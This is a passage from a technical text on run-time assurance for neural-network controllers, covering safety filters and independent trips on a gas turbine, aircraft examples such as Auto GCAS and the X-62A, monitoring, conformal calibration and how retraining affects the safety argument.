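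Aircraft designers have tried two approaches to conflicting limits. One research system uses separate monitors and responds to the most urgent danger first, so it might climb away from the ground and leave its permitted airspace. The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System handles the ground and other aircraft together, so it can reject an escape from another aircraft that would fly the aircraft into a hillside. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes it as the first of its kind for combat aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues note that integration gives better manoeuvres but greatly increases cost and development time. With separate monitors, somebody must still rank the dangers in advance. The ranking is easy for the power-station turbine, because losing the flame stops production while a burst disk can kill people. It would be harder for an aircraft engine, where losing the flame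 means losing thrust.

### Why the turbine keeps its overspeed trip

The overspeed trip is still necessary when the filter has a valid proof, because the filter and the backup both act through the fuel control valve. If that valve sticks open, the rotor will accelerate even if the filter calculates the right command. The trip should therefore have its own speed sensors, electronics and shut-off valve.

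The trip is also much simpler. It compares one measured speed with one number, so a technician can test it by feeding in a rising speed signal and checking that the valve closes at 103.2 percent in the required time. The filter needs an acceleration estimate, a model of the backup and a correct value for the delay. An error in any of them can make the filter act too late, but the trip uses none of them during operation.

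The trip can't replace the filter, though, because it protects only against overspeed and does so by stopping the machine. Each emergency shutdown reduces output and shortens disk life. An operator would not accept a network that caused one every week, even if the trip worked every time.

Separate hardware doesn't guarantee independence either. A technician who calibrates every speed sensor against the same faulty instrument can make the filter and the trip wrong by the same amount. Different maintenance schedules, or different types of sensor, reduce this risk. If the filter works well, the trip may go for years without acting, so operators need to test it regularly.

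### Auto GCAS and the F-15

Auto GCAS has the strongest record in service, although it bounds a human pilot rather than a learned controller. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. As the student's instructor shouted "two recover" for the third time, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

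The system simulates this one manoeuvre continuously and starts it when the predicted path, plus a safety buffer, meets the terrain on a digital map. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 pilots. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of the crashes in which an F-16 flies into the ground under control.

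This is excellent for the pilots, but certifying a network might require a far more reliable backup. The earlier example assumed that the backup would fail to correct one dangerous error in 10,000, whereas a system that prevents 98 percent of crashes misses one in 50. With this system as its backup, a network that made a dangerous error every 100,000 hours would cause an accident about every 5 million hours, instead of every billion.

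Auto GCAS also has an easier task than a turbine monitor in some ways. Pilots are rarely about to hit the ground, whereas a network that saves fuel by running close to a limit could trigger its monitor every few minutes. Auto GCAS doesn't act during landings or aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt it. Its record therefore shows that a simple backup can rescue a machine from a controller nobody can verify, but provides little evidence about how well this works when the controller needs rescuing often.

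NASA used a more cautious arrangement for the neural network mentioned earlier, which it flew on a modified F-15. The network changed the settings of a conventional flight controller based on the difference between the aircraft's intended and actual motion. After trials on a ground test bench, NASA planned flight tests in a limited part of the flight envelope. It simulated the failures instead of damaging the aircraft.

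Bosworth's project summary, *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System*, separates the flight control software's conventional mode from the enhanced mode used for research. Restricted flight conditions, safety logic that could return the aircraft to its conventional mode, and the pilot all limited the effect of the neural network. In the flights, the network helped when engineers made the aircraft less stable, but gave little or no benefit when they simulated a failed control surface. The oscillations in some of these flights illustrate that a network can interact badly with a pilot even when each command is within its permitted range. The tests didn't cover real damage, the rest of the flight envelope or operation without a pilot.

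### A hazard analysis of a bounded network

Engineers can look for such interactions before a flight. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a planned test in which a neural network trained by reinforcement learning would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed leader. One candidate aircraft was the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to test experimental controllers.

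The network would have three layers of protection. A filter would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside its permitted airspace. An envelope monitor would check quantities such as airspeed, load factor, angle of attack and how fast the control surfaces moved, and would hand control to a safety pilot if any of them left a restricted range. This range is smaller than the aircraft's full flight envelope, which leaves the pilot some room to recover. The pilot could also take over at any time.

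The method, systems theoretic process analysis, covers accidents in which every part works as designed as well as those in which something breaks. Analysts ask how each signal between the parts could cause harm. A signal may be sent in the wrong situation, be missing when needed, last too long or end too soon, or come too early or too late. The analysts then work out how each case could arise and write requirements to prevent it.

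Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues listed five kinds of accident, from death or injury to a failed mission, and six hazards that could lead to them. They also listed 14 scenarios that could cause these hazards, including the loss of satellite navigation, an interrupted data link, a pilot distracted by the network's behaviour, and a malicious takeover of the aircraft. Many of the scenarios could cause more than one hazard.

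Several of the resulting requirements concern the filter rather than the network. Its corrections must not exceed what the aircraft's structure and the pilot's body can withstand, or take the aircraft outside its flight envelope. It should act only when necessary. If a fault prevents it from producing a safe command, it must send an error signal that automatically gives control to the pilot. A design that passed on the network's command whenever the filter crashed would violate this last requirement, although it might look harmless in a test where the network's commands are safe.

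The analysis also exposed a problem with changing limits during operation. If the crew sets a new airspace boundary, the aircraft may already be too close to avoid crossing it. The analysts therefore require the software to check that the new boundary is achievable before sending it to the filter. The example turbine needs the same check, because if an operator lowers the permitted speed while the rotor is accelerating, the new limit may be out of reach. A planned change can wait until the rotor is steady, but a sensor failure lowers the trip setpoint immediately from 103.2 to 102.8 percent, and a rotor heading for 103.1 percent will trip.

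The analysts also addressed soft constraints, which are preferences that a test may briefly violate, such as keeping the leader in sight and staying out of its jet wash. They would use these constraints in training but not enforce them with the filter, so the safety pilot has to know that the filter won't prevent violations. In the turbine, disk wear could easily become a soft constraint if engineers include it only in the training score.

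The study was done on paper and produced no flight data or failure probabilities. It left open how large the buffer between the filter and the envelope monitor should be, and how many missed dangers and false alarms are acceptable. Many of its requirements end in a contingency plan or a handover to the safety pilot. An unattended turbine would need an automatic response in each case.

### Machine-learning agents on the X-62A

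Machine-learning agents have since flown the X-62A in mock air combat. According to DARPA, the US military's research agency, the aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, some against a crewed F-16. Over the same period, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Safety pilots were on board but, by DARPA's account, did not have to take over during the dogfights.

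These flights are good evidence that a restricted envelope and a ready pilot let engineers test new versions quickly on a full-size aircraft, but they are weak evidence about reliability. Even if all 21 flights had used the same software and none had needed a takeover, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the chance of needing one would be 13 percent per flight. The flights also didn't test whether the automatic layers would be enough without a pilot.

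### Cooling data centres

Data-centre cooling is more like the turbine, because a learned controller runs industrial equipment for months without a pilot. In 2018, Google and its AI company DeepMind described a system that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the software selects the one with the lowest predicted use among those that meet a set of safety constraints. It discards combinations for which its predictions are too uncertain.

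The data centre's own control system then checks the selected settings against the operators' limits before applying them. Operators can switch off AI control at any time, and conventional rules take over. The network therefore has two barriers and a backup, much like the proposed arrangement for the turbine. Google and DeepMind reported that energy savings grew from 12 percent to around 30 percent over the first months, as the system collected more data.

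The energy savings show that a learned controller can still be beneficial under tight constraints. But the trial didn't test protection against a fast failure. A data centre warms up over minutes, so the control system has time to check a command and the staff have time to notice a bad one. In the five minutes between two cooling decisions, the turbine's network would issue 6,000 fuel commands, and a single wrong one near the boundary could cause a trip.

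## Monitoring the controller, the machine and the assumptions

A safety filter with a valid proof can still act too late if the fuel valve has become slower since engineers measured it. The filter, the backup and the trip all depend on assumptions about the hardware, the sensors and the operating conditions. Any of these assumptions can stop being true while the machine runs, so engineers must monitor them as well as the machine and the network. The turbine's numbers in this section are illustrative.

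### What to monitor

| Subject | Check on the turbine | Problem that the other checks could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Machine limits | Rotor speed and gas temperature | An overspeed from a cause that nobody listed |
| Operational design domain | Air between −10 and 40 °C, natural gas, both speed sensors working | Running at −15 °C while speed and gas temperature are normal |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Distance from the current readings to the nearest training data | 80 percent speed at 38 °C, which is inside the domain but rare in the data |
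| Predicted and measured response | Acceleration after each fuel command | A valve slower than the recoverable set assumes |
| Accumulated wear | Damage sum for each disk | A network that respects every limit but ages the disk early |
| Backup interventions | Number per month | A network that needs rescuing more and more often |
| Health of the monitors | Test signals, and a counter that must change every 50 milliseconds | A crashed monitor, which raises no alarms |

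Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, sorts monitors by whether their data come from the network's inputs, internal state or outputs, or from the state of the whole system. A monitor of the internal state looks for patterns of active nodes that accompanied poor performance in tests. The table has no such monitor because engineers would have to revalidate it each time they retrained the network, whereas the checks on speed, valve response and wear don't depend on the network's weights.

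The backup intervenes too rarely to be monitored by a check every 50 milliseconds, so engineers have to count its interventions over weeks. Suppose a healthy turbine averages two interventions a month. If they occur independently, the chance of seven or more in a month is about 1 in 220. In a fleet of 100 turbines, a healthy machine will reach seven roughly every two months, so a count of seven justifies an investigation but not an automatic shutdown.

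The last row matters because a monitor that has stopped working raises no alarm, which looks the same as a healthy turbine. In the aircraft design that Hobbs and colleagues analysed, a faulty filter sends its fault signal over the same link as its commands. If that link breaks, the fault signal can't arrive either, so the receiver should also treat silence as a fault.

### False alarms, misses and delay

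A monitor that checks 20 times a second makes 72,000 checks an hour. If each check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, the operator gets 72 false alarms an hour and will soon ignore them or turn the monitor off.

One remedy is to require three alarms in a row. If errors were independent, the chance of three together would be one in a billion, and the operator would get one false alarm in about 14,000 hours. But errors are seldom independent. Electrical interference, for example, may last half a second and affect ten successive checks. If each false alarm has a 90 percent chance of continuing into the next check, the 72 false alarms an hour arrive in about seven clusters, and nearly six of those clusters still contain at least three alarms in a row.

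The rule also delays the monitor's action by two checks, or 0.1 second. At an acceleration of 4 percent per second, the rotor gains 0.4 percentage points in that time. If the handover to the backup depends on this monitor, the highest permitted speed falls from 100.8 to 100.4 percent.

The other remedy is a higher threshold. Suppose the monitor compares predicted and measured acceleration. In a healthy turbine, the difference follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 percent per second, and a sticking valve adds 1.0 percent per second to it. The table assumes independent errors.

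| Alarm rule | False alarms per hour | Average time to detect the valve fault |
|---|---|---|
| Difference above 0.93 | 72 | 0.08 second |
| Difference above 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.20 second |
| Above 0.93 three times in a row | 0.00007 | 0.47 second |

Waiting for three alarms therefore adds at least 0.1 second. A fault this small exceeds the threshold on only about 59 percent of checks, so a run of three takes longer on average. Engineers have to choose the rule based on the time available and the smallest fault that matters, and they need recordings from the real turbine to find out how its errors cluster.

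Slower machines allow longer waits, but waiting still carries some risk. For a taxiing aircraft, He, Schumann and Yu (*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*) ignore network outputs outside the normal range if they last less than two seconds, and suggest allowing no more than three such lapses in 20 seconds. A separate rule raises an alarm when the aircraft points more than 10 degrees away from the runway's direction for more than ten seconds. At 5 metres per second, the top speed in one of their example rules, the aircraft could move nearly 9 metres sideways before that alarm.

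### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Ordinary software can check whether the system is inside its operational design domain by comparing each reading with its permitted range. Recognising an unfamiliar input inside the domain is harder because the combination of readings may be unusual even when each reading is normal.

When the inputs are a few physical quantities, a monitor can measure the distance from a new input to the nearest training point, but engineers must first decide how many degrees of air temperature count as much as one point of speed. Distance works badly for camera images because a small shift of the camera changes almost every pixel. *Assurance Monitoring in Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* instead describes training a second network on the same kind of data. One option is an autoencoder, which compresses an input and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction is usually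 poor when the input is unlike the training data, so the reconstruction error can be used to measure how unfamiliar the input is.

The score measures how unfamiliar a situation is, so it doesn't show whether the controller is right. A sudden loss of load is rare in the data, so it may get a high score just when the turbine needs a quick response. If the monitor then hands control to the backup, engineers must have already shown that the backup can take over in the middle of that event.

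### Conformal calibration

An unfamiliarity score has no natural threshold. Conformal calibration sets one from past cases, without assuming a bell curve or any other distribution.

Suppose engineers have 99 recordings of healthy two-hour runs. They take the highest score from each run, sort the 99 values, and use the 95th as the alarm threshold. A new healthy run is equally likely to rank anywhere among the resulting 100, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most 5 percent. In general, for *N* past cases and an error rate of at most ε, the threshold is the value at position

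k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Because each run supplies only one value, it doesn't matter that errors within a run cluster. A 5 percent chance per two-hour run means about one run with a false alarm in every 40 hours of operation, a great improvement on 72 alarms an hour.

The same method can limit missed warnings if engineers calibrate it on dangerous cases. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor meant to warn a test pilot 0.25 second before sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. The researchers simulated a rudder manoeuvre on aircraft with randomly varied properties until 50 runs had broken the limit. A simple linear model used the last three readings to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 second ahead. The monitor compared this prediction with past cases and raised an alarm if it was close enough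 to the unsafe ones.

They repeated this with ten data sets and 500 test runs, and the measured miss rate stayed below the chosen bound. But a simpler monitor, which used the predicted sideways acceleration as its score, distinguished safe runs better. For the turbine's speed limit, then, the predicted peak speed is probably a better score than similarity to past failures. The general method is more useful when nobody can write the limit as a formula.

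A threshold set from the 50 dangerous cases cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. Guaranteeing a rate of 1 in 1,000 requires at least 999 dangerous cases, which in practice have to be simulated.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the old cases and the new one are equally likely to have occurred in any order. A worn valve, a colder season or a retrained network breaks this condition. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which calibrates a failure monitor for robots on successful runs, states the condition explicitly. A monitor would be most useful on tasks the robot has not met before, but the paper notes that these are unavailable at calibration time.

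Like a failure rate from testing, the error rate is an average over the mix of conditions, so the rate on hot days may be much higher. A bound on either false alarms or misses doesn't limit the other. For example, a monitor that always raises an alarm has no misses, but it gives a false alarm whenever nothing is wrong.

Researchers have tried to relax the exchangeability condition. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes widening the error bands to allow for a change in conditions, but the guarantee holds only if the change stays within an assumed limit. Adaptive methods instead adjust the threshold during operation to keep the long-run error rate near its target. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) argues that the standard version treats trivial and disastrous errors alike, and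 proposes making the adjustment depend on how severe each violation is. Controlling a long-run average would still protect the turbine poorly, because one bad minute can destroy a disk.

### A taxiing aircraft with a badly trained network

Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace demonstrated a set of diverse monitors on a taxiing system. A neural network estimated the position of the runway's centreline from camera images, and a controller steered by that estimate. The engineers deliberately trained the network badly. They trained one version only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and they trained another on afternoon images and ran it at noon.

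Three monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline without the network:

- The GPS monitor added up measured velocity over time, and was the preferred source.
- The computer vision monitor looked for the painted line with conventional edge detection. It took over when GPS was missing or less accurate, and also corrected the GPS estimate.
- The inertial monitor added up measured acceleration, starting from the best earlier estimate, and served when the other two were unavailable.

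Software selected the estimate with the highest confidence. The engineers generated this software from a formal specification and proved it correct. If the predicted position was too far from the centreline, the aircraft slowed or stopped. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer needless stops on the runway. A fourth monitor checked whether the camera image resembled the training data, but Cofer used it only to decide when the aircraft could resume after an intervention.

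In the tests Cofer shows, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe despite the bad network. The project's page at Assured Autonomy also describes a simulated defect on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. This is good evidence that monitors using independent measurements can contain a fault in a learned component, but a few staged faults can't show how often the monitors would miss one. Cofer also asks whether the monitors and backup will always be easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they probably are, since GPS can measure position without interpreting a picture. The same is probably true for the turbine, because its speed sensors are simple. A simple monitor would be much harder to build for a network that has to recognise obstacles.

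### Centreline tracking at NASA

Cofer's engineers knew what was wrong with their network. NASA researchers started with finished networks for the same task and used statistical analysis to find where monitoring was necessary. Their program, SYSAI, used the results so far to choose the next simulated run down the runway, concentrating on the boundary between success and failure. This saved time because each run took about three minutes.

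He and colleagues found that, with a permitted deviation of 40 feet (12 metres), the success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. All the training images came from around 9 a.m. Earlier images were darker, and in the afternoon the aircraft's shadow fell across the runway. A later paper by He and Schumann, *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, turns this finding into a rule that the network may run only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. This rule is easy to check but rather crude, because it doesn't account for a dark sky at noon. The window also looks half an hour too long, since He and Schumann report that performance drops after 2 p.m.

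A spot of dirt on the camera lens did little harm in most parts of the image, but one near the horizon or close to the front wheel could make the system fail. A detailed analysis is useful here because a monitor that reacted to every spot would raise many false alarms. One of the two networks performed better overall but was more sensitive to dirt, so the monitor switches to the other network when a spot appears in a critical area.

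The later paper lists 28 monitoring requirements. Some apply to the aircraft, which must not stay near the right edge of the runway while pointing further right. Others apply to the network's outputs, which must not freeze or jump. The monitor checks for slow weaving and fast vibration by splitting the position signal into frequencies. The same technique would suit the turbine's fuel command. The monitor also limits how often it switches between components. The published success rates come from a flight simulator and describe the taxiing system, so they don't measure how often the monitor would miss a failure.

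### Checking a certificate during operation

When a proof certificate is a neural network, verifying it over every possible state can take too long. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check only the states the machine could reach soon.

At each step, the monitor uses a model of the machine and the known bounds on its commands to calculate a region containing every state the machine could reach within a set time. The monitor doesn't need access to the controller. If the region contains no unsafe state, the check ends. Otherwise, the monitor searches between the current state and the unsafe one for the certificate's boundary, where the certificate's value is zero. The certificate is linear for each combination of active and inactive ReLUs, so the monitor can quickly test the certificate's conditions for that combination, then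 move on to neighbouring ones. If any test fails, the monitor triggers a backup or another safe response.

They tried this on a simulated satellite approaching another one, with six state variables and a new command every 0.1 seconds. Conventional verification took 50 seconds for the smallest certificate, which had two layers of eight nodes, and 253 seconds for one with four layers of eight nodes. It gave no answer within two hours for a certificate with eight layers of 16 nodes, but took 6 seconds to prove that a 16-layer certificate was wrong.

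The monitor needed less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when it looked 200 steps (20 seconds) ahead. It raised no warnings for the two verified certificates. For the others, the number of warnings in 323 runs depended heavily on how far ahead it looked.

| Steps ahead | Runs with a warning, 8 layers | Runs with a warning, 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 5 |
| 80 | 26 | 31 |
| 120 | 63 | 68 |
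| 160 | 113 | 124 |
| 200 | 164 | 181 |

Looking further ahead covers more states, including many that the satellite would never visit, so some of the extra warnings may be needless. Looking too few steps ahead leaves no time to respond. On the turbine at an acceleration of 4, the backup needs 0.1 second to take effect and another second to stop the acceleration, a total of 22 steps. The method adds two steps for computation, so the turbine's monitor would need to look at least 24 steps ahead.

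The timing result is encouraging, but it is an average, and a safety monitor has to finish on time at every step. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the check takes more computation near the certificate's boundary, where there is also the least time to respond. Like an offline proof, the check depends on the model, so the turbine would still need the comparison of predicted and measured acceleration.

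### Matching the response to the problem

Because emergency shutdowns cost output and disk life, engineers can define a series of responses in advance, with shutdown as the last.

| Response | Possible trigger on the turbine | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Record | A single unexplained difference in acceleration | Save the surrounding readings and the version of the weights |
| Warn | Seven backup interventions in a month, or wear ahead of its budget | Notify the operator, who has days to investigate |
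| Reduce authority | Unfamiliar inputs for two seconds at steady load | Restrict the network to a 3 percent trim |
| Hand over | Air below −10 °C, an unrecoverable next state, or a failed monitor | Give control to the backup until a release condition is met |
| Shut down | Measured speed at the trip setpoint, or a failed backup | Close the independent fuel valve |

The time available should determine the response. A warning is useless when the rotor is 0.4 seconds from the trip, while a disk wearing 5 percent too fast does not justify an automatic handover. The turbine must also be able to skip the milder responses, because a sudden loss of load leaves no time to try them first.

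Shutdown is not always the safest response. Although a power-station turbine can usually stop safely, an aircraft engine can't do so during take-off. Under the eCFR rules for gaseous diffusion plants, which enrich uranium, an operator who exceeds a safety limit must take the planned corrective action or shut down the affected process, unless a shutdown would increase the risk to the public or the staff.

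### After an exceedance

If the machine exceeds an operating limit, the operator needs to do more than stop it. For a nuclear reactor, the eCFR requires the operator to notify the Commission, review the matter and record the results. The gaseous diffusion rules explicitly require the operator to state the cause.

If the example turbine reaches 105.6 percent before its trip stops it, technicians should keep it shut down, save the recorded data and the installed weights, and inspect the disk for cracks and permanent stretching. They also have to add the event to the disk's damage record. The report should reach the people who set the limits, because they can't correct their assumptions if findings stay in the workshop, as the cracked MD-11 lug showed.

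The review then has to decide whether the limit or the controller was wrong, or something between them. If the network opened the fuel valve when it should have closed it, the operator should withdraw that version of the weights throughout the fleet, since every copy would make the same mistake. But the data might show that the load disappeared suddenly and the shut-off took 0.25 second to act instead of the assumed 0.15. Retraining would then fix nothing. The rotor can gain 8 × 0.25 = 2.0 points in that time, so until someone repairs the valve, the trip setpoint has to fall to

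105 − 0.54 − 2.0 = 102.46,

or 102.4 percent after rounding down.

One disk surviving 105.6 percent without damage is weak evidence that the limit is too strict, because the limit has to protect the weakest disk that the specification allows. Anyone who wants a higher limit should have to repeat the analysis and tests that justified the old one.

### When alarm counts fall

In simulations by He and colleagues of the same aircraft and network, almost every run failed when the permitted deviation was 30 feet, about half failed at 40 feet, and none failed at 50. Similarly, raising the turbine's alarm threshold from 0.93 to 1.2 cuts false alarms from 72 to 2.3 an hour without making the turbine any safer.

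*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes how practical drift can mislead an operator. People relax a safeguard slightly to improve performance, nothing bad happens, and they relax another. The risk rises above the approved level even though no incidents have been recorded.

Their illustrative example is a taxiing aircraft that must disengage its neural network when the network can't follow the centreline. In 32 tests before deployment, this safeguard worked 24 times, or 75 percent. To keep the runway busy, the operator then lets the aircraft deviate further before disengaging. In the next ten operations, the safeguard violates its original requirement four times. Combining both sets of data gives

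(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) ≈ 0.71.

With this figure and a higher estimate of how often the runway markings are hidden, the calculated chance of leaving the runway is 1.49 times the approved baseline, which is still in the same broad risk category. If the operator also delays emergency braking, the chance rises to about 15 times the baseline and no longer meets the safety target. The target may be missed before any aircraft has left the runway.

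This result depends on counting violations of the original requirement. If only one of the four violations also broke the relaxed requirement, the estimate would be 33/42, or 0.79, and the safeguard would seem to have improved. Denney and Pai therefore keep the measure fixed even when the operator changes the safeguard. Ten operations are too few to prove that the safeguard became worse, because the drop from 0.75 to 0.71 is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. For this reason, they also propose tracking the risk ratio over time.

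For the turbine, engineers should store the raw differences in acceleration as well as the alarms, so they can recount the alarms in old and new data using the same threshold. They should also compare periods with similar operating conditions, because a network that triggers the backup half as often in a mild month with few load changes may not have improved.

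## Retraining without losing the safety argument

Engineers will eventually want to change the network's weights to correct a mistake, save fuel or suit a new site. If every version needed its own 300,000 failure-free hours to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, few new versions would reach a turbine. To avoid most of this testing, researchers have proposed writing a safety argument that doesn't depend on the network, proving the important properties again for each version before installing it, or keeping the old proof and repairing only the part that a change has broken. The turbine's numbers in this section are illustrative.

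### Keeping the network outside the argument

Hobbs and colleagues pointed out that run-time assurance saves engineers from repeating the safety verification whenever the primary controller changes. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, an early draft of a theoretical paper, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out when this is true. They use "generator" for anything that proposes commands, such as a neural network or a language model. At each step, a verifier calculates a certified set of commands. If the generator's proposal is in the set, the machine carries it out. Otherwise a fallback controller takes over.

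The contract is a written condition that the machine must never violate. A command is viable if it keeps the machine within the contract and leaves it in a state from which the fallback still works. The result rests on three main assumptions:

- The certified set contains only viable commands. At step *t*, the probability of an error in the set is at most α_t, whatever the generator did before.
- The fallback keeps the machine within the contract if the earlier certified sets were correct. Engineers establish this at design time, with a remaining probability of error of at most η.
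- The generator cannot bypass the verifier. It has no other route to the fuel valve and cannot loosen the check.

Over *T* steps, it follows that

P(contract violated) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η.

If every certified set is correct and the design-time argument holds, no choice of commands can violate the contract. A violation therefore requires an incorrect set or a failure of the design-time argument, and its probability is at most the sum of the probabilities of these failures. The sum has no term for the network, so the bound holds for any replacement, even a hostile one that knows the machine's true state. It also holds if engineers replace the network during a run.

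The sum can get large, though. The turbine takes 72,000 steps an hour, so an error probability of 10⁻⁹ per step allows 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ violations an hour. A target of 10⁻⁷ per hour would require about 1.4 × 10⁻¹² per step, which nobody could demonstrate by testing. Wan and colleagues recommend making the check deterministic, so that it adds no statistical risk of its own. The bound then becomes Γ + η, where Γ is the probability that the true state leaves its estimated range at any time during the run. The turbine's filter already works roughly like this, because it calculates a cap and permits every command below it, but the cap would have to be safe for every speed and acceleration within the estimated range.

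### Repeated tries against a fallible check

It may seem easier to test each proposal separately, for example with a few random simulations. Suppose such a test wrongly admits 5 percent of bad proposals. In an example from Wan and colleagues, every available proposal is bad, and the generator keeps submitting new ones until the test admits one. If the test's errors are independent, the probability that a bad proposal gets through in *k* tries is

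1 − 0.95ᵏ,

or 40 percent after 10 tries and 92 percent after 50. The generator need not be hostile, since planning software often tries another plan after a rejection. If the test makes the same error on every proposal, the probability stays at 5 percent. If its errors never coincide, the probability is 50 percent after 10 tries and reaches 100 percent after 20.

The turbine's network sends 20 commands a second, one per step. If it proposes too much fuel for a full second and sensor noise makes the errors independent, the probability that at least one bad command gets through is 64 percent.

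The same arithmetic applies to engineers who retrain until a version passes an acceptance test. If the test wrongly passes 5 percent of bad versions, a team that submits ten bad versions has a 40 percent chance of getting at least one approved, even with fresh test data each time. If the team reuses the data, it may also gradually fit the network to the test. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, therefore calls for fresh evidence or a statistical correction when test results influence later versions.

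### How the network gets back into the argument

Some assumptions that seem to concern only the verifier also depend on the network. For example, a rule might skip the check when the network reports high confidence. After retraining, the network might report high confidence all the time, which would leave the turbine unprotected. Wan and colleagues treat such a rule as a bypass. By contrast, letting the network narrow the certified set is harmless, because every remaining command is still certified.

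Retraining can also invalidate the estimated range of states, though this is less obvious. Suppose engineers found that the acceleration estimate is at most 0.5 percent per second too low, but recorded all their data with the old network, which changed the fuel flow gently. If a new network changes the flow faster, the error might reach 1.0 percent per second. At an estimated acceleration of 4 percent per second, the backup would then have to take over at 99.5 percent speed instead of 100.2. Engineers must either use error bounds that hold for any commands the filter permits or measure the bounds again after retraining.

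Retraining also can't make up for poor sensors. Suppose a command is safe in one state and dangerous in another, and the sensor readings look similar in both. Let α be the probability that the verifier admits the command in the dangerous state, and β the probability that it refuses the command in the safe one. Wan and colleagues prove that

α + β + δ ≥ 1,

where δ measures how well the readings distinguish the two states, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. If δ is 0.3 and α may be at most 0.01, the verifier must refuse the safe command at least 69 percent of the time. A new version that saves fuel by running closer to the boundary may meet such refusals more often, and only better measurements would reduce them.

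The result also assumes a single verifier between the network and the machine. If the network also controlled the compressor's vanes through a separate verifier, engineers would have to redo the risk calculation.

### What the contract leaves out

The guarantee covers only what the contract states. Suppose the turbine's contract requires that the rotor never exceed 105 percent speed. A retrained network could meet that requirement and still trip the turbine every week, because the turbine trips at 103.2 percent. It could also wear out the disk early, like the network whose larger stress range cut the disk's life from 20,000 to 13,500 flights.

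The new version may also need the backup more often. Suppose the old network needed two interventions a month, the new one needs 40, and the backup fails once in 10,000 interventions. The expected time between backup failures drops from about 420 years to 21. The theorem still holds, because η has to cover the worst possible network, including one that needs the backup constantly. But few backups are good enough to keep η small in that case. The earlier estimate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, which multiplied the network's error rate by the backup's failure rate, is valid only if dangerous errors are rare. Engineers who assume this must recheck it for every version.

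Wan and colleagues treat the frequency of fallback use as a matter of performance rather than safety. This is reasonable if the fallback is nearly perfect and using it does no damage. Shutting down the turbine ages the disk, so the contract should at least include the wear budget, with the old controller as the fallback for wear. Trip frequency is harder to include because engineers can't tell from a single step whether a monthly count is too high. They would have to measure it for each version.

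### Training with or without the filter

How much a network relies on its filter depends partly on its training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes three methods: adding the filter only after training, using it during training, and using it during training while also penalising the network when the filter corrects it.

In simulated tests on over 1,000 random environments, *CBF-RL* (2025) found that networks trained only with a filter performed well with it but much worse without it. Networks trained with both the filter and a safety term in the reward could still reach the goal when the filter was removed. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) also warns that networks can come to depend on the filter, but notes that this is not a problem if the filter stays on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) recommends using the same filter in training and operation, so that the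 network experiences the filter's corrections during training and learns to avoid commands that trigger unnecessary corrections.

For a simulated drifting car, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports that the filter made large corrections early in training and smaller ones later. Two versions with the same data and filter could therefore differ in how much they rely on the filter because one trained for longer. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a filter need not lower the performance the network eventually reaches. The proof concerns the long-run limit of training, so little follows from it about any particular version.

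Engineers also have to decide which command to record for training. Suppose the network proposes to hold the rotor's acceleration steady and the filter instead lowers it at a rate of 3.6. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises training the part that predicts future scores on the executed command, because otherwise it credits the result to a command the machine never received. *Safety Filtering While Training* uses the proposed command for algorithms that learn only from runs of the network's current version, in effect treating the filter as part of the machine. The logs should contain both commands in either case because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, frequent corrections can hide an unsafe network.

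For the turbine, it makes sense to train with the installed filter and penalise its corrections. Engineers can then switch the filter off in simulation and count how often the network exceeds a limit.

### Making a proof the condition for installation

Another approach is to install a new version only after a proof succeeds. Calafiore and El Ghaoui build this condition into their training procedure. They train a network in simulation, fix its weights and look for a certificate. If they find none, they can change the network's design, start again from a certified linear controller, or continue training with the objective

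simulated cost + c × max(0, ν),

where ν measures how far the conditions for a certificate are from being met and *c* is a positive constant. The penalty disappears when the conditions hold. It makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so the network must still pass the final check.

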